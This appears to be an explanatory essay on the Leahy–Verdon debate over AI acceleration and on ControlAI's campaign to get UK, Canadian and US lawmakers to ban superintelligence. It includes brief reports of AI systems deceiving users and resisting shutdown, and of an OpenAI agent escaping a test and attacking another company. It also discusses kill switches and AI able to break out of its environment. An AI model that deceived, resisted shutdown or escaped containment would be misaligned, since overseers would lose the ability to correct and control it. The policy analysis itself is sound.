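The debate turned briefly to dangerous aliens, then to how much risk a civilisation should accept. As an invented example, suppose a society can repeatedly take a gamble that has a 90% chance of doubling its wealth and a 10% chance of destroying the society. On average, each gamble multiplies wealth by 1.8, so ten in a row multiply it by about 357, but the society has only a 35% chance of surviving all ten. A planner who cares only about average growth would keep gambling, while one who cares about survival would stop early. An accelerationist can object that this example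 leaves out the dangers of standing still, since a society that gave up powerful technology would be less able to defend itself if the aliens were real.

The debate then turned to whether growth is good in itself or only because of what it brings. According to Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Verdon briefly but clearly admitted that growth and free energy were not the only things he ultimately valued. This may be the most important concession in the debate, because growth can then conflict with something else he values, and he would need a way to decide between them. One reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that the usual word for whatever is most inclined to grow is "cancer", which tends to kill its host.

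They then spent about ten minutes on "is" and "ought", the point that facts alone can't establish what people ought to do. The Crooks theorem describes which processes are likely, and if nature really does favour whatever uses up the most energy, it will do so with or without e/acc to encourage it. Verdon therefore needs a separate premise that people ought to help. Leahy needs one too, because no experiment can prove that humanity should survive, but his premise is far easier to accept.

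#### War and open designs

Verdon's argument about competition is stronger, because a country that restrains itself may lose to one that doesn't. The debaters tested this by asking whether the designs of the F-16, an American fighter jet, should be open source. Most people who favour open software would hesitate to say yes, which helps Leahy argue against the open release of powerful AI.

The comparison arguably understates his case. Someone who downloads plans for a fighter still needs factories, engineers and rare materials to build it, while a downloaded AI model already works and needs only computers to run it. But a fighter is only a weapon, whereas the same AI model might write a school essay or find a flaw in a bank's software. Openness also lets defenders use whatever attackers have. Whether this helps depends on whether attack or defence gains more from AI, which they went on to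 discuss. The answer may differ between hacking and biological weapons.

#### Who would hold the power?

The longest part of the debate, about 36 minutes, was about institutions and regulation. It came right after about seven minutes on Leahy's plans. Verdon warned against excessive legislation and centralised control, and wanted society to keep a balance of power.

This fear deserves to be taken seriously. To enforce a limit on AI, a government has to know who owns the advanced chips, see what runs on them and be able to shut them down. The same powers would let it favour friendly companies or cut off critics. Large firms can afford lawyers and licences that smaller rivals can't, so the rules may protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Governments may also exempt their own armies and spies. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate,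 and a government that alone had powerful AI would need far fewer of them. A temporary pause might leave few of these enforcement powers in place, but a lasting ban would need them for as long as it was in force.

Leahy argued in the debate that society has to limit competition, and that the state ultimately enforces those limits by force. Verdon pointed out then, without much alarm, that this was badly put, but afterwards accused him on Twitter of calling for violence. Mowshowitz reasonably rejected the accusation, since Leahy was describing how all law works. But in this argument Leahy explained only why people need a state, not how they would stop this particular one from abusing its control over AI.

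Leahy's later position gives him a better reply to the charge that a ban would leave superintelligence in the hands of the state. A licensing scheme lets a few developers build what others may not, whereas a ban on superintelligence would apply to everyone, including governments. The race also concentrates power, because only a handful of companies can afford it, and if Leahy is right about control, a superintelligence would end up with all the power. This reply depends on states actually binding themselves, and there would still be inspectors with off switches. In Canada, Alfour asked for such switches in every data centre, but neither he nor Leahy said who would oversee the people controlling them.

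Mowshowitz, who agreed with Leahy more than with Verdon, complained that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and sweeping ones. He also thought that Verdon had asked Leahy some excellent questions and that many of them had no good answers.

### Could anyone enforce a halt?

Even people who share Leahy's fears may think a halt is impractical. At the Canadian hearing, the Liberal MP Abdelhaq Sari pointed out that borders matter in a nuclear arms race but that people can use an AI system from anywhere. Leahy conceded much of this. He said that uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are visible from space, and that data centres share some of these advantages for enforcement but open-source models don't. He added that export controls on software had a poor record, and that a superintelligence would probably be a computer file that nobody could ever delete.

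Leahy concluded that governments must act during development, before the AI exists as a file they would have to track down. This looks feasible for now, because the leading projects need enormous data centres and their owners talk openly about their goal. He told the committee that AI researchers "go to parties and brag about building superintelligence". But a ban would give them a reason to keep quiet, and a company could continue much the same research under a less conspicuous name.

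Another MP, Luc Thériault, raised a more cautious plan. A week earlier, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also warns of extinction, had told the committee that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible and had proposed building the technical and legal means to carry one out later. Leahy saw a lot of value in such plans but thought it too risky to wait for a visible superintelligence. He recalled asking someone at a large technology company whether they could shut down all its servers. They couldn't, because nobody there knew where all the servers were. Leahy told the story in support of stop buttons, but it also shows how hard an inspector's job would be. A halt seems enforceable against the few largest projects for some years, but less so as training gets cheaper.

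### What if rivals go ahead?

According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, the Conservative MP Michael Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty, and Alfour answered. He said that everyone loses once anyone builds superintelligence, which was also Leahy's answer on China. Until then, he argued, countries can still control their systems and gain a great deal from stronger ones, so there is a real race that only international agreements can manage.

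Alfour's answer is more candid than Leahy's earlier one, which rested almost entirely on the claim that control is impossible, but it also makes the problem look harder. If each step towards superintelligence brings military and economic advantages and only the last step is fatal, every country wants to stop as late as possible. Leahy himself says nobody would recognise the last step when they took it. A treaty would therefore have to stop countries well short of the danger, while they still had a lot to gain by cheating.

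Canada could meet two of Leahy's three requests on its own, and would lose little by doing so if he is right about the danger, but neither would stop a project in California or Beijing. Barrett also asked whether Canada could use its own AI models to defend itself against those of hostile states. Alfour repeated that everyone loses once superintelligence exists, but didn't say how much such defences might help before then.

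## What did ControlAI do, and did its campaigning work?

ControlAI says it helped bring about the Canadian hearings at which Leahy and Alfour testified. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, reports that one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 Canadian lawmakers in about half a year and prompted several hearings. ControlAI had developed its method in Britain, where more than 125 lawmakers eventually signed its warning. By December 2026 it had not won a ban on superintelligence in any country.

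ControlAI started in 2023 and grew out of Conjecture. Its *About Us* page names Andrea Miotti, who had worked on AI policy at Conjecture, as founder and chief executive. An early forum comment, *They often do things of the form “leaving out info”*, described the group as "launched and run by Conjecture folks". The ties stayed close. Adam Shimi, who co-wrote *The Compendium*, became a policy researcher at ControlAI, and Leahy joined as US director in 2026. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) called himself the originator of ControlAI's main strategy.

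### From deepfakes to extinction

ControlAI began with short campaigns, partly to start bringing in funding. It ran one around the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and another on the EU's AI Act. In early 2024 it campaigned against deepfakes, realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. It warned on its campaign page that anyone could make one from a single photo or a ten-second voice clip, and that people used them to commit fraud, harass others and create sexual abuse material. In an interview with TIME that January, Leahy defended the campaign as a first step.

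This was a plausible plan, since a parliament that has never regulated an AI developer is unlikely to start by banning the industry's main goal. But a lawmaker can vote to restrict deepfakes without having heard of superintelligence, so winning that vote would have brought the group little closer to its real aim.

The campaign also made some people trust ControlAI less. A critic on LessWrong wrote that its leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had strategically blended extinction risk with other harms. Another complaint was that the deepfake page cherry-picked statistics, and that its makers probably cared more about slowing AI down than about deepfakes. ControlAI's side answered that most people consider sexual images made without consent a serious wrong in themselves, and that the full arguments were in a separate policy report.

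Miotti replied to the charge of deception with a dated list of public statements. It included Leahy's remarks about extinction to the House of Lords in September 2023 and at the Cambridge Union a month later, and *The Compendium*, published in October 2024. Miotti asked his critics for sources and said it was hard to accuse a group of hiding extinction risk when the words were on its homepage.

The list shows that ControlAI's leaders didn't conceal what they believed. It includes nothing from the months of the deepfake campaign, but Leahy debated Verdon during that time, and ControlAI told TIME that a deepfake ban was a first step. The list doesn't show whether people who signed up to fight deepfakes knew what else the group wanted.

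A narrower complaint is better supported. ControlAI's account on X displayed a banner in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei appeared to give a one in four chance that AI would cause human extinction. As the early forum commenter pointed out, Amodei had put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. The banner used only the top of that range and described the outcome as extinction.

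ControlAI has since dropped the indirect approach. Miotti and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they talked only about extinction risk from superintelligence and did not try to make people dislike AI in general. They expected a ban to require governments to give up economic and military advantages, and thought only a clear understanding of the danger would keep politicians from settling for half-measures.

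The change began with *A Narrow Path*, the policy plan that Miotti published in October 2024 and that Conjecture's roadmap relied on. The plan has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI whose abilities its makers can't bound in advance, and license the largest training runs. In the second, a treaty and new international institutions keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. In the third, people develop a science of intelligence so that they can eventually build very powerful AI that stays under their control. The ban on unbounded systems would have made Conjecture's engineering ideal a legal requirement.

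### How a briefing became a signature

The plan needed governments to act on it, and Alfour, like Leahy, thought most politicians had never heard the case. He thought other AI policy groups worried too much about seeming respectable, as if they first had to overcome politicians' resistance. ControlAI's response was the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), a strategy of briefing lawmakers and officials one by one and asking each to take a public position on superintelligence. ControlAI published the DIP in March 2025, but its staff were already doing this in Westminster.

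ControlAI's staff started without any contacts in Parliament and wrote to members directly. García Martínez, who led the British briefings, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that two staff members attended most meetings and explained what superintelligence was and why AI researchers feared it. Parliamentarians were often surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. García Martínez found that a member's party mattered less than whether they had studied computing or worked on a problem such as climate change.

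At the end of the meeting, the staff asked the member to support a short statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

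ControlAI listed the members who had signed on a page of its website and showed the list to the next member. Supporters also introduced staff to their colleagues. Once a member had signed, staff could ask for something harder, such as a speech, an article or an amendment. They learned to raise these requests early after one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to say that going home "very aware" was no use without something to do.

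García Martínez held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, of which 140 were first briefings. She spoke directly to a parliamentarian in 126 of those briefings and only to staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

MPs and their staff told ControlAI, when it first showed them the statement, that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. By early December 2025 more than 100 lawmakers had signed it, The Guardian reported on 8 December. They included a former AI minister and a former defence secretary (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). The campaign's clearest finding is that politicians were much more willing to discuss extinction in public than people who worked with them had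 believed.

The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position. Signatories acknowledge that experts have warned of extinction, but the statement contains no call for a ban. Labour had already promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. García Martínez wrote that ControlAI's staff moved on to the case for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. Some did come to support prohibition, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many.

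She also reported that support spread faster once the campaign had 40 to 50 names, but the published totals don't show that this lasted. The campaign gained about seven supporters a month up to December 2025 and five a month from then until May 2026, when it reached 125. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the figure at more than 125 at the end of July. Growth may have slowed because the staff had turned to harder goals. They had begun to count public declarations from lawmakers they had briefed, either about extinction risk or about preventing superintelligence, and had recorded 21 in the UK by spring 2026.

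### Was this unusually fast?

lgonza and a co-author tried to answer this on the Effective Altruism Forum by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclosed this, and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

The paper compared campaigns of different sizes, methods and subjects by how many supporters each had recruited, how long it took and how many staff worked on it. ControlAI had recruited 125 lawmakers in 16 months, or about 94 a year, with roughly three people working on Parliament. Of the politicians it met who weren't already supporters, about 48.5% signed afterwards. The paper concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top of the group and that donors concerned about extinction should give it more money.

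The overall rate is impressive, but it combines MPs with peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only 93 of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. The table counts only MPs, using the totals that lgonza and the co-author collected.

| Campaign | What it wanted | Lawmakers | Time | Lawmakers a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
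| ControlAI | Binding rules on powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

On this measure ControlAI only equals Zero Hour, and its lead comes entirely from peers and devolved members, who are less useful for passing a law through the House of Commons. The Big Ask was faster on both counts, although its supporters only had to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little. It also had more than 120 staff and a coalition of over 100 organisations. Two of the other comparisons hardly help, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors.

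The annual rate also depends on the start date. lgonza and the co-author counted from December 2024, but García Martínez was already briefing members and asking for their support that September. Counting from September lowers the rate from 94 a year to about 75. The conversion rate covers only people who had agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the message than the rest of Parliament.

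In ControlAI's defence, its subject was new to most members, whereas the climate campaigners could build on years of public concern. It was also competing with a large industry. Government records show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. As lgonza and the co-author acknowledged, the comparison isn't fair, because the companies concentrated on ministers while ControlAI went to ordinary members. But in Britain ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, so the companies were talking to the people who mattered most for passing a law.

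### From signatures to law

ControlAI's influence is easier to see in what some supporters did after signing. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Hansard also records that, in another Lords debate three weeks earlier, a peer asked the British government for nearly the same three things that Leahy requested in Canada the month before, including an international ban.

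The first attempt at legislation came in March, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed amending a cyber security bill to let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* said it could become the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

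On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban superintelligence outright. ControlAI had written it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. The draft goes some way towards solving the problem in Leahy's testimony, that people might recognise a superintelligence only when it was too late. It defines one as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. But prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for such a system, because ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* also covers three kinds of precursor:

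- Resources, above all computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their chips and for what.
- Skills, including the ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous weapons without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these.
- Accelerants, chiefly AI that does AI research. A lab could still use AI in its research, but a person would have to specify or approve the goals and methods before each major stage.

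An individual who tried to build a superintelligence, or recklessly risked building one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

Miotti had told Friedman that a ban could leave many harmless specialised applications untouched. That may be true of a program that reads medical scans, but the draft would cover much ordinary work on general-purpose models. A developer that deliberately made a model better at independent hacking, even to help defenders find flaws, would risk prosecution even if it had no interest in superintelligence. The draft also leaves ministers to write the detailed precautions, so a company couldn't tell from it exactly which work was legal.

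The bill has little chance of passing. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). The government had already declined to support it, saying that a ban wasn't the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel had written in July that the bill would force the government to reckon with the threat, so he may have seen it mainly as a way to apply pressure.

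Britain still had no binding rules specifically for frontier AI in December 2026. Ministers had given much the same answer for a year. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister telling Parliament in November 2025 that superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that AI was already regulated. In May 2026, another minister pointed to rules that apply where people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, according to Hansard. Neither answer covers the training of a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

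The government moved closer to ControlAI's language. In a speech on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek an agreement on human oversight and the disclosure of risks. Sobel had asked for AI safety to be part of that presidency, and ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, though before Burnham took over. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. ControlAI wanted the reverse order, with a national ban leading to an international one.

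It is hard to say how much of this movement ControlAI caused. García Martínez also credited outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test and attacked another company, and the public panic over extinction followed in September. ControlAI didn't create these events, but it was in a good position to use them because it had already briefed well over a hundred parliamentarians.

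In the United States, Miotti and colleagues reported that ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress in five months with about one staff member. ControlAI supported the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that Rep. Lieu's office announced after the OpenAI incident. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their definition of superintelligence is much wider than the British one. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running. Congress has passed neither bill, and Pinsent Masons thought a ban was unlikely to get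 far against a Republican majority and an administration that wanted faster AI development.

ControlAI argues that it could do much more with more money. Miotti and colleagues estimated a roughly 10% chance of an international ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and 30% with $500 million. Two of them had arrived at these figures separately, but mostly by gut feeling. Forum readers objected that this was no basis for a fundraising claim. The British results can't support the estimate either, because they show how to get a politician to sign a statement, but what governments do afterwards is uncertain.

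Some readers feared the briefings could backfire. Warnings about AI had helped persuade Elon Musk to co-found OpenAI, and politicians who learned how powerful superintelligence might be could decide to build it first. Amadori replied that decisions in a democracy involve many more people than a founder's choice to start a company, which should favour caution if those people understand the danger. Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, gives some support to both sides. She told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.
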